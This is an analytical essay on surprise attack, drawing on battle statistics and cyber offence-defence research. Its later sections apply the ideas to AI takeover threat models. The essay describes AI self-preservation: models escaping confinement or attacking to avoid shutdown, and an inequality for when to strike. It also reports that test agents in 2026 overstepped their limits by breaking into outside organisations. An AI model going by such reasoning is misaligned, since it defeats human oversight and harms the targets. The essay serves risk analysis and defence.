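Famous cases cannot show how often surprise works, because a surprise that fails seldom becomes famous. A large collection of battles is a better source, such as the 168 military operations that Whaley examined in *Stratagem* (1969), drawn from sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968. Of these, 68 were strategic operations that opened a war, campaign or major battle with surprise or deception, and Whaley believed they were nearly all such operations in the period. Another 47 were smaller operations that also used surprise or deception, and the other 53 were battles that, according to his evidence, involved neither.

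Whaley scored surprise by counting how many of five things the defender had failed to foresee: whether an attack would come, and its time, place, strength, and style (weapons and tactics). He then compared the outcome with what the attacking commander had intended. The percentages below combine his categories.

| Things the defender failed to foresee | Operations | Defeat | Well below expectations | About as intended | Well above expectations |
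|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59% | 24% | 15% | 2% |
| One or two | 58 | 16% | 19% | 47% | 19% |
| Three to five | 50 | 2% | 24% | 40% | 34% |

After removing the most extreme tenth of the cases, Whaley also found that attackers who achieved surprise inflicted 5.3 casualties on average for each one they suffered, compared with 1.1 for attackers who did not. In 1987 the military analyst Trevor Dupuy, who also studied past battles numerically, called surprise the greatest of all combat multipliers, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities* (2019).

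The contrast in Whaley's table is probably too strong. He warned that battles without surprise were "grossly under-represented". Having few such battles would not by itself distort the percentages, but he selected the ones he included, and nobody knows how typical they are. Skilled armies may also be better at both achieving surprise and fighting, in which case some of the success attributed to surprise would be due to their skill.

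A more serious problem with Whaley's method was that it treated lopsided casualties, or results far above or below expectations, as clues that surprise or deception was present, as he explained in the introduction to the 2007 reprint. If researchers look harder for surprise in lopsided victories than in ordinary battles, they will find it more often in the victories. Whaley also admitted that he had never been comfortable with his crude measure of surprise.

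A commander planning a surprise needs a different figure, because the plan may not achieve surprise. Whaley's tables contain 84 operations in which the attacker used deception, and 74 of them achieved surprise. About 69 per cent of operations with surprise went as intended or better, compared with 17 per cent of those without. An attacker who tries deception therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of doing as well as intended or better (0.88 × 0.69 + 0.12 × 0.17). The true chance is probably lower, because failed deceptions leave fewer traces for historians.

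A list of selected cases can overstate how common deception is. *Military Deception in Focus*, a study in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of operations in a random sample of 40 battles, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80 per cent. Deception appears in about 84 per cent of Whaley's strategic cases, but he included only operations that involved surprise or deception. The random sample measures how common deception is, so it does not correct his figures on success.

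Whaley's outcomes also concern single operations. A commander can achieve everything he intended in a battle and still lose the war. Korea in 1950, which is in Whaley's collection but not among the twelve cases above, illustrates the difference. In September an American landing at Inch'on outflanked the North Korean army and forced it out of all the territory it had occupied. About ten weeks later China surprised the American-led forces near the Yalu river. General Douglas MacArthur had thought China could sustain at most 60,000 troops in Korea, but it had brought in about 300,000, and his army was soon in full retreat. Neither surprise won the war, which ended in an armistice in 1953.

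The collection also supports the model's claim that warnings rarely prevent surprise. The defender received some warning in every case Whaley studied, and he attributed at most four of 61 strategic surprises mainly to the attacker's secrecy. False alarms preceded 17 per cent of the surprises, compared with 5 per cent of the battles without surprise. He concluded that attackers often cause the defender's mistake. He thought this was true even of Pearl Harbor, which Wohlstetter had explained by the difficulty of picking out real warnings from a mass of irrelevant ones. On his account, a defender can overlook a weakness because the attacker has directed the defender's attention elsewhere.

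### Jumps in technology and a "digital Pearl Harbor"

A new technology can suddenly make an old defence inadequate, so it also matters how often technology jumps ahead. AI Impacts, the group for which Kokotajlo wrote about the conquistadors, searched about forty historical trends for such jumps. By 2020 it had found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier pace, including the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The group examined many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump in them, so jumps are probably less common across all technologies than in this sample.

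A jump in capability does not always bring a lasting advantage. The Atlantic cable of 1858 cut the time to send a message from days to minutes, but it failed within weeks, and there was no durable link until 1866. Many software advances are also much smaller than the jumps AI Impacts looked for, which were at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits.

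People have predicted a sudden, crippling computer attack since at least 1991, when the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2002 the US Naval War College and the research company Gartner ran a war game called Digital Pearl Harbor, whose participants concluded that attackers would need about $200 million and five years of preparation. Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" in 2012.

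Serious attacks followed the forecasts. The White House estimated that the NotPetya worm of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's forces relied on. The timing closely matched the forecasts, but the attack did not decide the invasion's outcome. No computer attack is publicly known to have crippled a major power or settled a war.

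That record lowers the odds without making them negligible. If the yearly chance of such an attack had been constant since 1991, it could have been as high as about 8 per cent and still be consistent with 35 years without one, at the 95 per cent confidence level (0.92³⁵ is about 0.05). The chance has probably not been constant, since both software and attackers have changed. States may also have saved their best resources for higher stakes than any that arose in this period, as Axelrod's model implies. On the other hand, the warnings may have prompted some of the improvements that kept them from coming true.

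The name also describes a less severe attack than many people who use it seem to have in mind, since a digital attack could match Pearl Harbor in every respect and still leave the victim able to recover and win.

### What limits a new attack capability

Attackers with better tools do not automatically do more damage. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which draws on a panel of practitioners, describes several forces that hold them back.

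One is that an attack has many steps, and the improvement may affect only some of them. A criminal may have to choose victims, get in, find something valuable, collect the money and launder it. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole attack becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

If finding and exploiting a flaw takes 40 per cent of the work and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole attack becomes only about 1.6 times faster. Even if exploits were instant, it would be only about 1.7 times faster. If AI speeds up every step tenfold, however, the attack becomes ten times faster. The Golden Gate Institute therefore expects a large effect once new capabilities together cover all the steps that limit attackers. The PaperCut agents came closer to that than earlier tools because they handled many of the steps from comparing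 the software versions to breaking in.

Attackers may be limited by something other than technical skill. One panellist thought that spies and state attackers are generally limited only by the intelligence they need about a target. Criminals can run out of easy victims. Another panellist said that ransomware attacks surge when an easy exploit appears, then fall within a couple of weeks, once the gangs run out of vulnerable organisations.

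Fear of retaliation restrains some attackers who could do more. A ransomware gang apologised after one of its affiliates hit a children's hospital, and states with vulnerable networks have reason not to start exchanging attacks. This restraint can disappear in wartime and may never have applied to a small group with little to lose. An attacker can also fail to enforce its own limits. The PaperCut agents broke into servers in countries listed as off limits.

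Defenders also adapt. Each attack gives them a chance to notice the method and block it, and companies that share what they find can protect others before they are attacked. Adapting can take a lot of resources. After Inch'on, American and allied ships kept threatening further landings on North Korea's coast, and by one estimate nearly 80,000 North Korean and Chinese troops stayed near the port of Wonsan to guard against an assault that never came.

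These forces act at different times. A missing skill or fear of the consequences can stop an attack before it starts. Sharing information, blocking a known method and running out of easy victims mostly limit the attacks that follow the first one. These last three are good reasons to doubt that a new tool will produce an endless rise in crime, but weaker reasons to doubt that one well-prepared attack could succeed.

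Rapid change also makes adaptation harder. An attacker can try an unreliable tool and discard it if it fails, while a defender has to test each change before putting it on every machine. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused computer outages. The Golden Gate Institute therefore expects fast progress to favour attackers until conditions settle, and notes that they may not.

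### The case that attackers keep the advantage online

Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who has worked on computer security at the White House, gives more weight to the attackers' side. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, argues that attackers have had the advantage across the internet as a whole for decades. He does not claim that they win every contest. He separates five levels of analysis:

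- a single computer, network or program and the threats to it;
- one attacker against one defender;
- the continuing struggle between rival teams inside networks, often networks that belong to neither;
- campaigns by one state against another;
- all attackers and all defenders on the internet.

Even if a defender does well at the first four levels, the internet can still be vulnerable at the last. Patching one server against the flaw in log4j, a widely used software component, was manageable, but the flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices. A company that had patched its own devices could still depend on suppliers that had not.

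Healey attributes the advantage to the internet's design, which put availability ahead of security, and to the number of machines that run the same software. He cites simulations in which chains of failures became far more likely once 43 per cent of machines shared a single exploitable flaw. Other research found that the internet resists random failures but could crash if 5 to 15 per cent of its most connected points were removed. An attacker who succeeds against shared software can spread the effort of one discovery over many victims.

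The evidence depends heavily on how researchers count. One of the most complete datasets in international relations contains 267 incidents over a decade, while a leading security database covered 5,258 confirmed breaches in a single year. The Russian intrusion through the software company SolarWinds could count as one campaign, 110 organisations that the attackers actively entered, or 18,000 that had installed the corrupted software. Healey also warns against generalising from Stuxnet because it was so specialised. He compares doing so to studying the car industry through Rolls-Royce.

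Trends in detection are equally hard to interpret. In 2016 defenders took months or longer to discover nearly 70 per cent of breaches, and by 2020 they discovered a similar share within days. Healey thinks the improvement probably reflects the rise of ransomware, because a gang that wants payment has to announce itself. Defenders have made some clearer gains. The internet once relied on two exchange points and 13 root servers, which help to find web addresses. By 2021 it had more than 1,100 exchange points and 600 root servers.

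Healey's argument is strong evidence that attackers will keep finding weaknesses and getting in. It is weaker evidence that they will make a decisive gain, because they can have an advantage across thousands of attacks even if each one has only a limited effect. In the SolarWinds case, the attackers actively entered fewer than 1 per cent of the organisations open to them. However, Healey expects some states to turn from quiet spying to wide and rapid destruction as their rivalry grows, and he thinks escalating attacks could push the internet past a point from which it would be hard to recover.

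He also concludes that the most valuable defences protect everyone at once, as automatic updates do, because a defender who repairs one machine at a time cannot keep up with an attack that reaches millions. This conclusion fits the other cases. In the table's terms, such a measure closes a shared flaw at many targets without adding depth to any of them.

### What to check before applying the model

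An analyst who wants to know whether sudden exploitation is a realistic threat to a particular system needs evidence about the defender as well as the attacker:

- Which routes has somebody tested recently, and which did the defenders dismiss because they thought an attack too slow, costly or difficult?
- How often do the defender's own testers find the flaws that outsiders later report, and what share of their findings does the defender fix?
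- How much can the attacker send through the opening? For an army this depends on roads and fuel, and for an exploit on how reliably it works and how many machines it fits.
- How long does the attacker need to get from entry to irreversible harm, and how long does the defender need to stop it? An exercise with an active defence can measure both times.
- What remains if the first barrier fails? A backup that uses the same password, or a reserve that depends on the same commander, may fail together with the thing it is supposed to replace.
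- What does the attacker stand to gain, and what would it fear? The answers bear on when it would strike as well as whether it would.

The two times in the fourth question are the hardest to measure and the most informative. Without them, an analyst can often say that a breach is likely but has little basis for calling it decisive.

A slower model, in which many limited gains accumulate, often fits better. One sign is an attacker who grows stronger with each success, as Pizarro did when he recruited allies and as ransomware gangs do when they spend one victim's payment on attacking the next. Another is a target that recovers from each attack but ends up a little weaker, for example because spies keep copying its designs or its security costs rise every year. A third is harm spread over many attacks. If removing the worst attack from the record would leave most of the damage in place, the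 defender should put more effort into countering repeated attacks than into surviving one great surprise. Such a record cannot rule out a first decisive attack, so the defender still needs enough depth to survive one.

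## Whether the model fits an AI acting on its own

People directed every attack compared so far. Even the PaperCut agents, which strayed from their orders, worked for a person who had picked the software, the targets and the day. An AI acting on its own would choose these itself. Jim Mitre of RAND described that possibility in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre imagined an AGI escaping its confines, acting across cyberspace and, in the extreme, resisting attempts to turn it off.

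Slammer and WannaCry also spread without anyone directing them, but they followed instructions written in advance. An AI acting on its own could change its plan when a defender blocked a route of attack. The argument for applying the sudden-exploitation model to such an AI starts with the plans it might find.

### Strategies that people cannot foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine every move it might make, but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not knock the board over. Even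 a perfect player of noughts and crosses is containable, since anyone who knows the basic strategies can force a draw.

In the strong form of the idea, the agent knows facts that people do not, so they would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces, but would not see from a sketch of an air conditioner that it could cool the house, because they lack the physics that explains why it works.

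This supports the claims that an overlooked weakness exists and that the attacker finds it first. A defender cannot list an attack route that nobody can imagine, and might dismiss it even after seeing it described.

But an unpredictable strategy can still fail. Yudkowsky himself notes that an AI could search among possibilities that people handle badly and still be less competent than they are overall. Layzell's evolved circuits surprised him by picking up radio waves, but they failed at the task he had set.

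An 11th-century builder who understood the sketch still could not have made the air conditioner, because it also needs a compressor, a refrigerant and a supply of electricity. A plan that depends on unknown facts may also depend on unknown equipment, and the time needed to build that equipment gives the defender a chance to notice.

A defender can sometimes stop a plan without understanding it. Barriers such as torpedo nets, which Pearl Harbor lacked, protect against methods the defender didn't foresee, as long as the attacker still has to pass through a place the defender has covered.

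Developers face the same difficulty when they try to show that a model is safe to release. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out how a developer might argue that a model does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattack (*Safety case template for frontier AI*, 2024). The developer can list the ways a model might help with familiar kinds of attack and test it on each. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues accept that such a list may be impossible for new kinds of attack. The developer would instead monitor how people use the model and what attacks occur, revise the argument when something new appears, and show that it can respond in time. They noted that, as of 2024, no release of a language model had led to a new kind of attack.

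Monitoring resembles the waiting strategy in Böhme and Moore's model, and it has the same weakness if the first attack is decisive. It also depends on the developer being able to act on what it learns, which is harder if the AI model is open for anyone to copy. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers of open models may need more foresight before release.

### The "blitz" and the single-domain claim

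*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025), an analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, describes two ways an AI might try to take over. In the slower one, people come to depend on the AI throughout the economy and perhaps in government, and it attacks once it controls enough resources. In the "blitz", an AI attacks during its development or shortly afterwards. This AI may be superhuman at hacking or just very fast, but it is only about as good as a person at long-term planning.

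The blitz would exploit weaknesses in existing systems. Otto and SammyDMartin mention mass cyberattacks on power, finance and communications, along with blackmail and extortion. The AI would try to cause enough chaos to keep itself from being shut down, then gather resources, perhaps by paying people to build robots for it or threatening them if they refuse.

This attacker relies on existing systems, so it avoids the delay of building a new weapon. In the inequality B + C < D, fast hacking shortens B, the time to get in. C, the time to make the gain irreversible, looks much longer because the AI would have to recruit people and build robots, and defenders could use that time to cut it off from money and computers. The chaos might also hurt the attacker, since an AI that brought down the power supply could lose the data centres it runs on.

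If an AI needed to grow from a foothold, as Kokotajlo's conquistadors did, its first strike would not have settled the matter.

Otto and SammyDMartin favour a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which several imperfect layers cover one another's holes. They say the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in a single domain that is sufficient for takeover, such as hacking or manipulating people. They call this the single domain theorem.

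The theorem is true by definition, because a domain "sufficient for takeover" is one in which victory brings takeover. It therefore cannot show that any such domain exists, but it does clarify that defenders must rule out every domain that is both sufficient and winnable. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, an attack achieves something if it succeeds on one route, and here success on one route would bring takeover. If there were five candidate domains, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being both sufficient and winnable, there would be about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one was. The 10 per cent is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure.

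Their own example shows how hard it is to find a single domain. In it, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. The AI has to evade containment, persuade a person, control the weapon and then coerce its targets. If each of these four steps faced an independent defence that stopped half of all attempts, about 6 per cent of attempts would get through all four (0.5⁴).

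That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful. If people staff every layer, an extraordinarily persuasive AI might talk its way through all four, and the layers would protect little better than one. A defender can reduce this danger by using layers that fail for different reasons, for example by adding a physical disconnection that no conversation can undo.

The two writers also think attackers have a general advantage, because a defensive AI has to obey the law while a hostile one can steal money and take over other people's machines. They concede that the defender may have more money, more staff, public trust and the help of the authorities. They speculatively rate biology as strongly favouring attack at present and computer security as moderately favouring it. Healey's evidence about the internet illustrates that attackers can have the advantage in a domain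 without winning there.

Whether the model fits also depends on what counts as victory. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a RAND scientist, argues that AI could not easily cause human extinction. Even if that is right, an AI could gain lasting control of something important while leaving almost everyone alive.

### Wonder weapons

In his testimony, Mitre treats AI that acts on its own and "wonder weapons" as separate problems. A wonder weapon is a capability that emerges suddenly and gives whoever has it first a decisive advantage. His example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with cyberattacks. Such a strike would satisfy all four claims of the model, at least within cyberspace, but Mitre says only that AGI might make it possible.

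In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that the model fits an AI acting on its own. He objects to arguments that credit AI with any ability the laws of physics allow. If a defender disconnects its nuclear command system from outside networks, for example, someone making such an argument can suppose that the AI brainwashes the officers instead. No defence can work if the AI is always assumed to have another ability that defeats it, so Fearon asks what even a superintelligent system could not do.

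Randomness and complexity limit what an AI can predict. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. Nor can an AI reliably predict a single event that depends on countless hidden interactions. Even if an AI designed an excellent drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories and reorganise the army, and they would disagree about how to do it.

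These limits matter most for a strike meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs, and hit them all at about the same time, without a realistic rehearsal. If the plan had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them would work is about 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The defender can lower that chance further with decoys. A cyberattack on the command system would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would need to follow it with something else. Fearon concludes that a country with well-protected nuclear forces would keep its ability to retaliate. He is less confident about conventional war, where a one-sided lead in hacking could help greatly in the short run.

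Fearon takes no position on an AI with its own aims, and only part of his argument applies to one. Hidden information and slow factories would hinder any attacker, but nuclear deterrence works by threatening something the attacker values. An AI with copies in several countries might have no territory or population to threaten, and a retaliatory strike would hit the people near the computers it used. However, an AI would have to acquire the army and administration that a state already has to hold its gains after a successful first strike.

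Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, sets aside the possibility that AI could take control of military forces on a large scale and start a war. He calls it unlikely and avoidable in the near term but gives no argument for this. He focuses on what leaders believe, because fear of a rival's wonder weapon could provoke an attack even if the weapon would never have worked.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare ways to counter new military capabilities, instead of staking its safety on reaching AGI first. They have rival states in mind, but resilience would also help against an AI acting alone, because it reduces what any attacker can gain from a first strike.

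### Whether it would attack early or wait

Otto and SammyDMartin give three reasons why an AI that could plan might reveal its intentions before it was nearly certain to win. It might expect its developers to shut it down, which would make even a poor chance of success better than none. It might want something much smaller than control of the world. Or it might overestimate its chances. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that a model facing replacement within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us".

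A simple comparison shows when Ord's reasoning applies. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds now, r the chance that a later attack would succeed, and s the chance that the system survives unchanged until then. If it cares only about winning eventually, it should attack now when:

p > s × r

If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of success now and a 60 per cent chance later, the system should wait unless its chance of surviving until then, s, is below about 8 per cent. Quick replacement makes s small and so favours attacking now, much as low persistence does in Axelrod and Iliev's timing equation. But a capable planner could raise s by behaving well or keeping a hidden copy. It might also accept replacement if it expected the next model to share its aims. Ord's argument therefore fits a system that expects not to survive and expects its successor to have different aims.

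If there were many such systems, the least patient would matter most. Suppose that each secretly estimates how many years it needs to prepare. The right answer is ten, and the estimates are correct on average but vary with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack would come when the lowest estimate ran out:

| Number of hostile systems | Average time of the first attack |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 years |
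| 10 | 6.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years |

Among a thousand systems, the first to attack moves more than six years too soon and probably fails. Defenders would learn that AI systems were prepared to attack, and could then look for the others.

This result assumes that the systems make independent mistakes. Models that learn from similar data, or are copies of one another, may share their errors. If nine-tenths of the variance in those errors were common to all thousand systems, the first attack would come after about eight years on average. By then the attacking system would be much closer to ready, and many of the others would be about to attack too.

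A failed attack also works as a warning only if people interpret it correctly. They might mistake a clumsy attempt for an ordinary malfunction, or conclude from it that hostile AI is not dangerous. The second mistake would be especially tempting because the systems that attack first would tend to be the worst judges of their own strength. Their failure would therefore be weak evidence about the systems that waited.

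Early failed attempts are also less likely if a system goes from harmless to overwhelming in one step, because there would be no stage in between when it might try and fail.

### Whether abilities arrive in jumps

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It calls this the approximate continuity assumption.

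The assumption that AI abilities won't leap without warning lets defenders test protective measures on present models, find out which fail, and prepare for the next level of capability instead of every conceivable one. For example, developers can strengthen the isolation of test systems before a model becomes able to copy itself out of them. If abilities could leap without warning, developers would have to defend against arbitrarily powerful systems at all times, which the DeepMind researchers regard as impractical.

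They can tolerate some surprises, but a jump should not take a model from complete inability to reliable success at a task. Jumps should also be rare, and each should affect a narrow skill, because weaknesses in other skills will then probably limit what the model can do in practice.

Their evidence suggests that progress on broad measures is smooth. One study they cite predicted scores on collections of tasks to within 20 percentage points when computing power rose tenfold. Progress on individual tasks is less regular, but most of the reported jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. The researchers found only a few cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct, and the two they describe both followed roughly tenfold increases in computing power.

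Smooth progress on each part of a task can still produce an abrupt change in the whole. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. If a model had to complete every step in turn, with no second attempts, its chance of finishing would rise as follows:

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

When the success rate at each step improves steadily by nine percentage points, success at the whole task goes from rare to likely. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge a version of this problem. Some apparent jumps disappear when researchers choose a smoother measure, but users and victims care about whether the whole task succeeds. Defenders could see the change coming if they tracked each step, but would get little warning from completed attacks alone.

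Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier trend was modest and mostly confined to writing exploits, so defenders could plan for a surprise of that size. But its results on the Firefox test would have surprised anyone relying on the older model's record.

Neither result tests the assumption directly, because both compare models by date or version, while the assumption is about inputs such as computing power and research. A sudden improvement would be consistent with the assumption if it followed an equally sudden increase in those inputs.

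Because of that distinction, the continuity assumption doesn't guarantee defenders the time they need to adapt, which is measured in days and months. The DeepMind researchers expect that AI systems able to do AI research could greatly speed up progress, perhaps enough to look like a jump in calendar time, without violating continuity as they define it. They say safety work would need to speed up too, with AI doing much of it. Project Glasswing is a discouraging precedent, because AI sped up finding flaws in open-source software far more than fixing them.

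A surprise could even come from a model already in use. The researchers note that people outside the developer may discover a better way of prompting a model or connecting it to tools. If the method made the model much more capable, many users could suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety. Defenders who watched only for new models would miss the change.

### Unauthorised break-ins in 2026

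OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations without authorisation. One part of the argument is therefore no longer speculative, because agents have crossed a real boundary that their developers meant them to respect.

The break-ins do not show that the agents wanted power or were working against their developers. An agent given a goal in a test may go out of bounds because doing so seems to help it reach that goal. Of the three reasons Otto and SammyDMartin give for early attacks, pursuing a limited aim requires the least planning and no wish to take over. The difference in motive does little to reduce the harm to the targeted organisation, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the agent would do next, because an agent that wants only to finish its task has no reason to hide, recruit or keep what it has taken.

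The agents' conduct and the weakness of their confinement were more surprising than their skill, which was already publicly known. AISI had reported in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks. Developers who accept the continuity assumption are supposed to strengthen isolation before such abilities arrive, and the break-ins show that they had not done enough.

The agents got in, but nothing public suggests that they made a decisive gain or did anything irreversible with their access. The incidents also don't show whether a system that could plan would wait for better odds. They include only agents that acted while people could find out, so an agent that was still waiting would not be among them.
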